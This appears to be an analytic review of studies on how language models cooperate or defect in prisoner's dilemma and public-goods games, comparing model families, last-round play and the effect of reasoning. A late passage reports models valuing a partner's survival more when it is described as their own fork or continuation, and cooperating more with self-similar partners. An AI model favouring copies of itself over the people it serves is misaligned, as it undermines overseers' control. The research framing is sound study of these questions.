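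On these scores, the invented reciprocator is nice, retaliates three times out of three, never makes trouble and copies every time. The coin-flipper is not nice, makes trouble on two of four occasions and copies five times in nine. It also has a perfect retaliation score, because it met only two unprovoked defections and happened to defect after both. To avoid such flukes, Fontana and colleagues ran each game for 100 rounds and repeated it 100 times. They also asked the models questions about the rules and the history. The models mostly answered correctly, so confusion about the game is less likely to explain their play.

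Each of the models' opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1 across opponents. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time, except against an opponent that always cooperated, when it cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time. Llama 2 mostly defected until the opponent's cooperation rate passed about 60 to 70 per cent, then mostly cooperated. All three models were usually nice, but none was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once against any opponent.

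The design limits what these profiles can show. A random opponent doesn't respond to retaliation or forgiveness, so the best response is to defect throughout, and a model that played this way would score badly on two of Axelrod's three virtues. Niceness is also nearly automatic against a hostile opponent, because one that cooperates only 20 per cent of the time defects in the first round of four games in five, leaving the model little chance to defect first. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a more varied field of 240 classical strategies and did find niceness, provocability and generosity in language models. Many of those strategies respond to what a model does, which gives models a reason to show these traits.

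### Strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, measured the four probabilities directly and called the result a strategic fingerprint. They entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with classical strategies. Strategies that scored above average gained more copies in the next phase. One tournament matched three language models with a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. Each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last.

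| Model | Cooperation rate | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

Claude and GPT-4o mini cooperated at almost the same rate, but Claude was twice as likely to cooperate again after exploiting its partner. Gemini cooperated nearly as often overall but hardly ever after being exploited. Claude's distinguishing trait is leniency. Payne and Alloui-Cros read its numbers as a sign of unusually high reciprocity, but by the contrast defined earlier, it was the least reciprocal of the three, with 0.31 against 0.34 for GPT-4o mini and 0.45 for Gemini.

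A fingerprint leaves out the first move, which matters a lot in short games. In another tournament, each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, so a match averaged 1.3 rounds. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves there, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as unconditional cooperation. But its p_CD was 0.167, which corresponds to five retaliations in six exploited rounds. The model opened with cooperation almost every time and seldom had a second move in which to retaliate. Gemini almost always defected from the start.

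These fingerprints also combine a model's choices against all its opponents. Most rounds after mutual defection come from matches against unforgiving or random players, while rounds after mutual cooperation come from matches against friendly ones. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a random player to the population, Gemini's probability of cooperating after being exploited (p_CD) rose from 0.034 to 0.110. They interpret this as adaptation to a noisy environment. The rise could also reflect a change in which opponents exploited Gemini, and only a comparison of p_CD against each opponent would distinguish the two explanations.

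### Naming a strategy from noisy play

Language models seldom follow a textbook rule exactly, so researchers also ask which rule fits best. Fontana and colleagues used a statistical method that scores each candidate strategy by how likely it is to have produced the observed moves. Llama 3's play was closest to grim trigger against every random opponent. But an opponent that cooperates half the time will probably defect within the first two rounds of a 100-round game, and from then on grim trigger is the same as constant defection, so the label depends on only a few opening moves.

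Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to identify a player's strategy from the sequence of moves and outcomes in a game. For training, they generated artificial games played by always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, and added noise to some of them by flipping 5 per cent of the moves at random. The best classifier was a long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and so can treat a stray move as an error. It identified the strategy correctly in about 94 per cent of the noisy games.

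Huynh and colleagues then applied the classifier to ten-round games between language models and kept only the games in which it gave both players' labels a probability above 0.9. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5 per cent, and for GPT-4o, at 34.1 per cent. The most common label was always-cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 31.7 per cent, and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large, at 29.9 per cent. The paper's conclusion describes Llama as frequently defecting throughout, which doesn't fit the reported shares.

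The 94 per cent accuracy applies to artificial players that use one of the four rules. But the classifier must give every player one of its four labels, even the coin-flipper above, whose record breaks both tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift in four rounds. A probability above 0.9 means that one label fits much better than the other three, but that label may still fit poorly. Some records fit several rules perfectly. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, fit always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Huynh and colleagues gave such a record every label that fitted, which raises the shares of all three rules. They acknowledge that ten rounds may be too few to show settled strategies and that four labels cannot describe hybrids.

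In a later paper, Han and colleagues, including most of the same researchers, fixed part of this. They first check whether any rule matches a game exactly, and use the trained network only when several rules fit equally well or none fits. The network correctly labelled 98.5 per cent of artificial games like those it was trained on and 93.6 per cent of games at a noise level absent from its training data. Most games played by real language models matched no single rule cleanly. No rule exactly fitted the play behind 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat labels and 97.1 per cent of the win-stay-lose-shift labels. Han and colleagues therefore treat a label as the rule that a model's play resembles, not as the strategy it is running. They also count the rounds that break the nearest rule, which needs no classifier. For GPT-5.4 Nano, this averaged about two in ten, the highest noise level at which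 they had validated the network. These results leave only weak evidence for the earlier finding that several models favour win-stay-lose-shift.

### The last round

Players can also be sorted by what they do in the final round, if they know it is the last. Affonso distinguishes terminal cooperators, which mostly cooperate to the end; strategic exploiters, which cooperate until the final round and then defect; and unconditional defectors, which defect from the start. Over ten rounds, terminal cooperators and strategic exploiters can have almost the same cooperation rate, because they differ only in the final round.

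A single final move is little evidence of why an agent made it. Both invented agents above defected in round ten, the reciprocator because its partner had just defected and the coin-flipper by chance. To show that the ending caused a defection, a tester needs many games in which the partner cooperated in round nine, and ideally a matching set in which the players didn't know when the game would end. Cooperation in the last round is ambiguous too. Affonso reads it as a sign that a model values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not have applied backward induction.

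### Concern for the other player's payoff

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. Psychologists measure it outside any game, by asking people to choose between ways of dividing money or points with another person. The measure could therefore separate concern for the partner from cooperation that is only a means to future gains.

With the same payoffs, that concern can produce surprising behaviour. Suppose an agent considers only the current round and gives weight w to its partner's payoff and 1 − w to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5(1 − w), so the agent cooperates if w is above 2/5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1, so it cooperates if w is above 1/5. An agent with a weight between the two therefore defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. If it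 expects its partner to repeat its last move, it will appear above the diagonal on the two-axis chart, as though it rewarded defection, even though it has only a moderate, constant concern for the other player. By contrast, an agent with no such concern can choose tit-for-tat.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tried the measure on eight language models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. The models played a centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take three-quarters of a growing pot and end the game, or to pass. The researchers told the models to act with orientations taken from human participants. Models given more prosocial orientations were less likely to take the pot at almost every step, and these instructions brought the models' choices up to 70 per cent closer to people's. But when the researchers measured the models'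 own orientations with the standard task, the results changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. The models could follow a described orientation without having a stable one of their own, so a single measurement is poor evidence of a model's values.

### Written reasons

Language models can also explain their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for a short rationale before every move and collected nearly 32,000. Two other language models, one from the Gemini family and one from the Claude family, then labelled a random tenth of them by whether each mentioned how long the game might last and whether it included a view of the opponent's strategy.

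The coders gave the same answer for 84.0 per cent of rationales on the question about the game's length and 86.6 per cent on the question about the opponent. Raw agreement overstates the coders' reliability when one answer is common, because they will often agree by chance. If each had said yes to the question about the opponent three-quarters of the time, they would have agreed on 62.5 per cent of rationales by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which would give about 0.64 in this case. The disagreements were systematic, as the Gemini coder required an explicit guess at the opponent's type, such as tit-for-tat, while the Claude coder accepted any reasoning that referred to the opponent's past moves.

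Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons a model gives help produce its moves. Gemini mentioned the game's length in about 94 per cent of its coded rationales, compared with 76 per cent for OpenAI's models. Gemini also adjusted its play far more as games got shorter. In one rationale, it wrongly calculated that a match with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average. It then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. They also report that after an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2 per cent of the time when they considered the opponent's thinking in their rationale, and never when they didn't.

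The last comparison is partly circular. A sentence such as "they defected, so I will defect" counts as considering the opponent under the looser definition, and a model that retaliates is likely to write one. The rationale and the move also depend on the same history, so they would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. The mistaken calculation is better evidence that the rationale influences the move, because the error seems to have affected the choice, but it is a single case. Some rationales don't support the move. In one, OpenAI's model wrote that there was a 75 per cent chance the game was about to end, and then cooperated to build trust.

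Fontana and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations that a model gives after it has moved, which they regard as justifications that may be invented. A rationale written before the move can at least influence it, but may still not reveal a motive. Human writing about these games often mentions trust and mutual benefit, and a model can reproduce that language whatever determines its choice. A reciprocator and an exploiter waiting until round ten to defect could also both write, "I will cooperate to keep my partner's trust." To test whether a reason affects the move, a researcher would have to alter the reason, leave the history unchanged and see whether the move changes.

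## How much do cooperation rates differ between model families?

In Affonso's comparison of 25 language models from seven developers, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Affonso argues that a model's developer is a better predictor of how cooperative it is than its size, generation or reasoning ability. The evidence supports part of this claim, but the models did not all face the same partners, and other experiments rank the families differently.

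### Twenty-five models and ten games

The models played 38 games, including auctions and bargaining. The cooperation rates come from ten of them: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared harvest, a shared restaurant bill and a game about a crowded bar. Most of the ten lasted ten rounds. The prompt described the payoffs in words, gave the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves. It labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, so a model could not favour an option because of its name.

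The cooperation rates, in per cent, fall into two groups. Frontier models are a developer's most capable ones.

| Developer | Frontier group | Mostly cheaper group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0 | Haiku 4.5: 39.8, or 39.3 with thinking |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-5.3: 23.0 | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
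| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7 | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; 2.5 Flash: 28.5, or 26.5 with thinking; 2.0 Flash: 8.3 |
| Others | | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4; Ministral 14B: 37.5; DeepSeek R1: 36.6; DeepSeek V3: 31.0; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 |

Affonso calls this a 48-fold divergence. The ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero. If that rate fell from 1.5 to 0.75 per cent, the ratio would double. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is a fairer measure. It is about 0.52 for cooperation, compared with 0.06 for success in coordination games and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing what others will guess. Models from different developers therefore differ far more in cooperation than in these other skills.

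But some of the ten games are poor measures of cooperation. In the harvest game, players keep what they take unless the total exceeds 70 units, in which case everyone gets nothing. Two players who take 35 each are at a Nash equilibrium and earn the highest possible total, so their only conflict is over how to divide the 70. The bar game rewards players for going when few others go, which makes it closer to chicken. The harshest prisoner's dilemma has a temptation payoff of 7, so players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating, as the first section showed. One of the paper's figures labels the pooled rates as prisoner's dilemma rates, but they cover all ten games.

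### The partners were different

The nine frontier models played only scripted partners, such as tit-for-tat, and played each combination of game and partner once. The other sixteen also played each other and copies of themselves, five times per combination, so their partners included habitual defectors such as GPT-5 Nano.

Most of the models reciprocate, so their cooperation rates depend on their partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves and after 4.5 per cent of their defections. If its partners cooperate in a share c of rounds, its expected rate in the rounds that follow is

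0.928c + 0.045(1 − c).

This is 72 per cent when c is 0.76 and 31 per cent when c is 0.30, so the same behaviour could place a model at the top of the table or in the lower half.

Affonso's published counts make it possible to estimate the effect. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds it responded to, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku 4.5's partners and 31 per cent for GPT-5 Nano's. Haiku 4.5 cooperated after 68.5 per cent of cooperative moves and 5.1 per cent of defections. From these figures, the two Claude models' rates after the opening round would be:

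| Partners | Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | 68% | 37% |
| Cooperating 72% of the time | 68% | 51% |
| Cooperating 50% of the time | 49% | 37% |

The gap in cooperation rates between Anthropic's large and small models shrinks from about 31 points to 17 or 12 when both have equally cooperative partners. This probably overcorrects, because how often a partner such as tit-for-tat cooperates depends partly on the model's own moves. Even so, much of the gap may come from the experimental design.

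Comparisons within each group are more reliable. Among the nine frontier models, the four from Anthropic cooperated most, and only Gemini 3 Pro's margin of error overlaps with theirs. Among the sixteen others, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first and Haiku 4.5 fourth, so Anthropic's lead is limited to its larger models. The very low rates are also reliable. GPT-5 Nano cooperated after only 2.1 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves, so more cooperative partners would hardly have raised its score.

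The claim that the developer matters most is weaker. For the twenty models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in the published rates, while which of the two groups a model was in accounts for about 38 per cent on its own. The groups differ in size, price and partners, so the data can't show which of these matters. Affonso cites a supplementary table as evidence that the developer explains more than size or reasoning, but the table contains only averages for each developer.

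### Reciprocators in several families

Affonso also sorts the models by their reciprocation and forgiveness rates. These depend less on a model's partners than its overall cooperation rate does, because each describes the response to one kind of move. "Strict reciprocators" cooperate after more than 60 per cent of cooperative moves and fewer than 10 per cent of defections. All six Anthropic models qualify, as do GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are "unconditional defectors", which seldom cooperate after either move. Unusually, Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after defections (22.2 per cent) than after cooperative moves (14.3 per cent).

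Affonso calls the three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", with forgiveness rates below 3 per cent. The evidence for separating Gemini 3 Pro from the strict reciprocators is thin. It cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections, while Claude Opus 4.6, a strict reciprocator, did so after about 8 of 179. Affonso also lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although its forgiveness rate of 1.5 per cent was lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

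### Do newer models cooperate more?

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over successive releases. Cooperation rates fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 and then 6.3 per cent for later Mini models, and from 15.1 per cent for the earlier Nano model to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models were in the same experimental group, so the comparisons are fairly reliable.

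The larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 recovered most of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Neither developer's models have moved steadily in one direction, so a buyer can't infer a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's.

According to the published rates, GPT-4o Mini defects in about 50 per cent of moves and GPT-5 Mini in 94 per cent, which is less than double. Affonso warns that a company replacing the first model with the second would get one that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

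GPT-4, an OpenAI model older than any of these, also defected persistently in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, the paper that supplied Affonso's prompt format. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. It was still reluctant to forgive when the researchers relabelled the options, reordered them or added a cover story. It resumed cooperating when told that other players sometimes make mistakes. When told exactly what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which is the best response to a partner that will cooperate regardless.

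GPT-4 earned more points in games of the prisoner's dilemma type than the other models the paper tested, including Claude 2 and Llama 2. The paper measured success by points, so GPT-4's unforgiving play counted as a strength, but it would lower the score on later benchmarks that measure combined welfare. Not all OpenAI models played this way. In Affonso's data, GPT-4o Mini forgave 18.3 per cent of defections, one of the highest rates of the 25 models.

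### The last round

The families differ most clearly in the final round, when a player can no longer lose anything by defecting. These are Affonso's cooperation rates for seven models:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
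| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games, according to studies that Affonso cites. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was well above that range and Gemini 3 Pro's was below it. The difference between the two models in round ten, the last round, accounts for more than a third of the 15-point gap between their overall cooperation rates.

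Opus 4.6 probably cooperated in the last round with nearly every partner that was still cooperating, so its rate of 57 per cent need not mean that it was undecided. If its usual conditional rates held in round ten, its partners must have cooperated in round nine in about 59 per cent of games, which is plausible for a mixture of reciprocators and defectors.

A more controlled experiment supports this reading. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng et al., 2026) matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with the same two kinds of scripted partner in twenty-round prisoner's dilemmas. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating, while earning more than the model. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation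 and its facial expressions after each round. Each model played 180 games.

When paired with the same partners, the model families cooperated at similar rates. Claude cooperated 56.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 per cent and Gemini 3 52.3 per cent. The partner's strategy mattered far more. The models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones.

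In the last round with a generous partner, however, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Each game had 20 rounds and half the games had a generous partner, so always cooperating in the last round of those games, instead of always defecting, adds 2.5 percentage points to a model's overall rate. That is enough to explain the actual gap of 2.3 points between the two models. An overall rate can therefore hide when it is risky to rely on a model.

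Gemini 3's last-round behavior varied between settings. It always cooperated in the last round when its generous partner had a good reputation, but not when the reputation was bad. In Affonso's experiment, where the prompt gave no reputation, Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 games.

### One-shot dilemmas told as stories

The ranking changes again when the models face a single decision in a realistic story. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of one of six games. In one of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Each of fifteen models reads the story from both sides and recommends an action for each side. The standard version contains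 no numerical payoffs or game-theory terms.

Both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 44 per cent in an earlier version of the benchmark with 2,009 scenarios. If each side chose by coin flip, both would cooperate 25 per cent of the time. Both sides defected in about 32 per cent of cases, and only one side cooperated in the remaining 21 per cent, apart from a few unreadable answers. Counting each side's choice separately gives a cooperation rate of about 57 per cent (47 plus half of 21). Human cooperation rates should be compared with this figure, because they usually count single choices too.

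Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on the benchmark's main measure, the share of all scenarios in which the two choices produce the highest combined payoff. It reached 87 per cent, followed by Llama 3.3 70B with 81 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 79. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 35 per cent and Qwen3 30B scored 33.

Seven models appear in both this study and Affonso's. The last column of the table estimates single choices in the same way as above.

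| Model | Cooperative moves, repeated games | Both cooperate, stories | Single choices, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 98% | About 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 75% | About 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% | About 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% | About 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 84% | About 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% | About 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% | About 65% |

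The two Claude models cooperated at high rates in both studies. The order of the other five nearly reverses between the studies, with the Gemini models cooperating more than Llama and the small GPT-5 models in repeated games but much less in the stories. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because when Cobben and colleagues ran thirteen of their models five times on a sample of scenarios, each model's overall score typically varied by less than two points.

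Gemini 3 Pro's results are the easiest to reconcile because it defected in both the one-shot game and the last round of the repeated game, which have the same incentives. Llama and the small GPT-5 models seem to respond to the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, most models defected, and on average both sides defected in about 91 per cent of games.

The stories also make cooperation hard to separate from caution. The cooperative option is often what a safety-conscious adviser would recommend anyway, such as restricting a dangerous product, delaying a risky release or reporting a breach. A model could score well by avoiding these risks, without giving any weight to the other player's interests. Claude Opus 4.5 loses its lead in the benchmark's stag hunts, where it reached the best joint outcome in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent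 for Gemini 3 Flash.

High scores in self-play also depend on meeting an equally cooperative partner. Cobben and colleagues recombined the models' answers to simulate games in which different models advised the two sides. In these pairings, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by about 44 percentage points. A drop of this size is expected because the other models cooperated in about 55 per cent of their individual choices, so even a nearly unconditional cooperator would reach mutual cooperation with them only about 54 per cent of the time. The models couldn't adapt to their partners because they made each choice without knowing which model was on the other side.

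Other families can also be more cooperative than Claude in one-shot games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told nine models how similar their partner was to them. Six of the models, including Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, always cooperated when told their partner was completely similar. Claude's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent, and the GPT model defected at every level of similarity.

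### What is a normal rate for people?

Affonso compares the models with people playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, who cooperate about 37 per cent of the time according to a meta-analysis. Fourteen of the 25 models exceed that rate, but they played repeated games, in which people have more reason to cooperate.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner throughout and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Only Anthropic's four frontier models clearly exceed the 56.1 per cent rate, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash are about level with it. The comparison is rough because the games and partners were different.

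Results for the open-weight models in the same paper show that a model can come close to the human average without behaving like people. People cooperated about half as much when they could not expect to meet the same partner again. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Phi did the opposite of people, cooperating 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones, yet its average over the two conditions was 39 per cent, close to the human average of 42.

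### Newer models and other ways to compare them

The newest models in these studies are Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested each in a simulated economy where models earn credits by completing tasks and pay for their own upkeep. A model whose balance falls below zero is shut down. The tested model chooses between packages that assign tasks and credits to itself and to another model.

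When the other model would not learn of the choice, Fable valued a credit for nearly any partner as much as a credit for itself. It also let its own instance shut down to keep the other running. The main exception was a partner that tended to spend its spare credits on video games; Fable was more willing to let that partner shut down. Sol valued the other model's credits as much as its own only when the prompt described that model as Sol's continuation, a fork of Sol, or a model with similar goals. GLM behaved much like Sol.

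This result fits the pattern of more cooperative Claude models. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, only one side chooses, so the test measures generosity without the risk that a partner will defect. Perrault and Wilder warn that changing how the task is framed can dramatically alter the models' behaviour.

Researchers can also have models write strategies, as Axelrod's entrants did, instead of choosing moves. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asks each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then has a model turn them into code. *Not a Monolith* (2026) uses a similar method to compare Chinese developers. When aggressive strategies played each other, those from Kimi K2.5 cooperated 2.5 per cent of the time and those from GLM-5.1 28 per cent. Chinese models, like American ones, therefore do not form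 a single family. The figures also reflect the conversion into code, which may have changed the meaning of a model's description.

### Does training explain the differences?

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate more because of constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to judge and revise its answers by a written set of principles. In this explanation, other developers rely more on people's ratings of answers, which would encourage cooperation less strongly.

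The most direct evidence on whether a developer's models resemble one another comes from the reasons they wrote for their choices. Affonso compared the vocabulary of 41,520 of these and found that Anthropic's models resembled one another, while each OpenAI model in the frequently tested group was closer to some other developer's models than to OpenAI's own. Anthropic's models also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models did. But the Haiku models share this resemblance even though their cooperation rates are about 30 points below those of the larger Claude models, so models that use similar language can still cooperate at different rates.

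The study doesn't vary how models are trained. The developers also differ in their data, model sizes and product goals, and any of these could affect cooperation. Affonso acknowledges that observational data can't identify the cause. A proper test would train copies of one base model by different methods and give them the same games and partners. Liu and colleagues' comparison of open models at successive stages of training comes closer to this, but it doesn't explain the differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini.

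## Does reasoning make models defect, and which rules restore cooperation?

Some researchers argue that reasoning models' long chains of thought make them less cooperative. The idea comes from research on people. In 2012, David Rand and colleagues reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to give than people who took their time. They suggested that people are intuitively generous and become more selfish when they deliberate, an interpretation other researchers still dispute. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether language models show the same pattern.

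### Thinking before giving

The first experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, in a one-shot, four-player public goods game. Each player had 100 points and either kept them all or put them all into a pot, which doubled before the players shared it equally. Contributing therefore added 100 points to the group's total but left the giver with 50 fewer. The prompt set no goal and described the best strategy and any future interaction as uncertain.

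GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. When Li and Shirado made it write five or six reasoning steps first, cooperation fell by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps the cooperation rate was 33 per cent. In another test, they let the model answer, told it to reflect and consider the outcomes, and asked again. This cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent, to about 41 per cent.

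A model that starts out cooperating 96 per cent of the time has little room to cooperate more. If the extra text had only made its choices more random, cooperation would have fallen towards 50 per cent. The 33 per cent rate after fifteen steps is too low for that, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give 33 or fewer heads less than once in a thousand tries. The 41 per cent rate after reflection is weaker evidence against randomness, because 100 tosses give 41 or fewer heads about one time in twenty.

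The reasoning steps also introduced a goal that the prompt hadn't set. In one trial, GPT-4o listed the consequences of giving and of keeping its points, compared them, and finished by protecting its own interest. A player can calculate that giving would leave it 50 points worse off, but that is a reason to keep the points only if it cares more about its own score than about the group's.

### Five pairs of models

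Li and Shirado next compared models with built-in reasoning to counterparts without it. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either kept 100 points or gave them to the partner, who received 200. In hundreds of points, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The table shows the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
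|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all ten comparisons, though DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without it. The first three pairs are separate models, which may differ in other ways too. For example, OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B provide a cleaner test, because users can switch extended thinking on or off in the same model. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning it on took Qwen from always cooperating to never cooperating, but lowered Claude's rate by only four points.

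o1 does not look purely selfish either. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split 100 points with a partner who has none and no say. o1 gave away 42 points on average, compared with GPT-4o's 50, and gave nothing in only 16 per cent of trials. Yet it defected in 84 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. It may have defected because it expected its partner to, or because it recognised the game and gave the textbook answer. Qwen with extended thinking gave away only 10 points, which is more consistent with selfishness.

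Li and Shirado also conclude that reasoning weakens the enforcement of norms, but their evidence is mixed. In one game, a model that had given points to an ungenerous partner could give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. All five reasoning versions punished less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. But when the victim was someone else, the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning versions punished slightly more often.

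Finally, groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game without knowing how many rounds there would be. On average, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points and all-o1 groups 740. These figures appear to be gains over what the groups would have had if every player had kept everything. Four players can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, each worth 100 points to the group, so the maximum gain is 4,000 points and the cooperation rates would be about 98 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 per cent for o1.

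In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, because under the game's rules a player who gives less than the rest of its group always earns more than they do. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less, partly because GPT-4o gave less and less when grouped with o1. The all-o1 groups also served their own interests poorly. Each player would have earned twice as much under full cooperation as under universal defection, and full cooperation under grim trigger is an equilibrium in this game if the chance of another round is at least one third.

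Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback rewards cooperative answers, while reasoning methods come partly from programs built to win zero-sum games such as poker. They did not test this possible explanation.

### A choice of groups

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would do the same, using a design from a 2006 experiment with people. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. In each round, every player:

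1. chooses between a group that allows rewards and punishments and a group that doesn't;
2. receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the members share it equally;
3. receives another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions can spend on one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes away 3.

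Each player ends the round with 52 tokens if all seven join one group and contribute everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes or uses sanctions. As in Li and Shirado's experiments, the prompts set no goal.

| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Share choosing sanctions | Share contributing 5 or less | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
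| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
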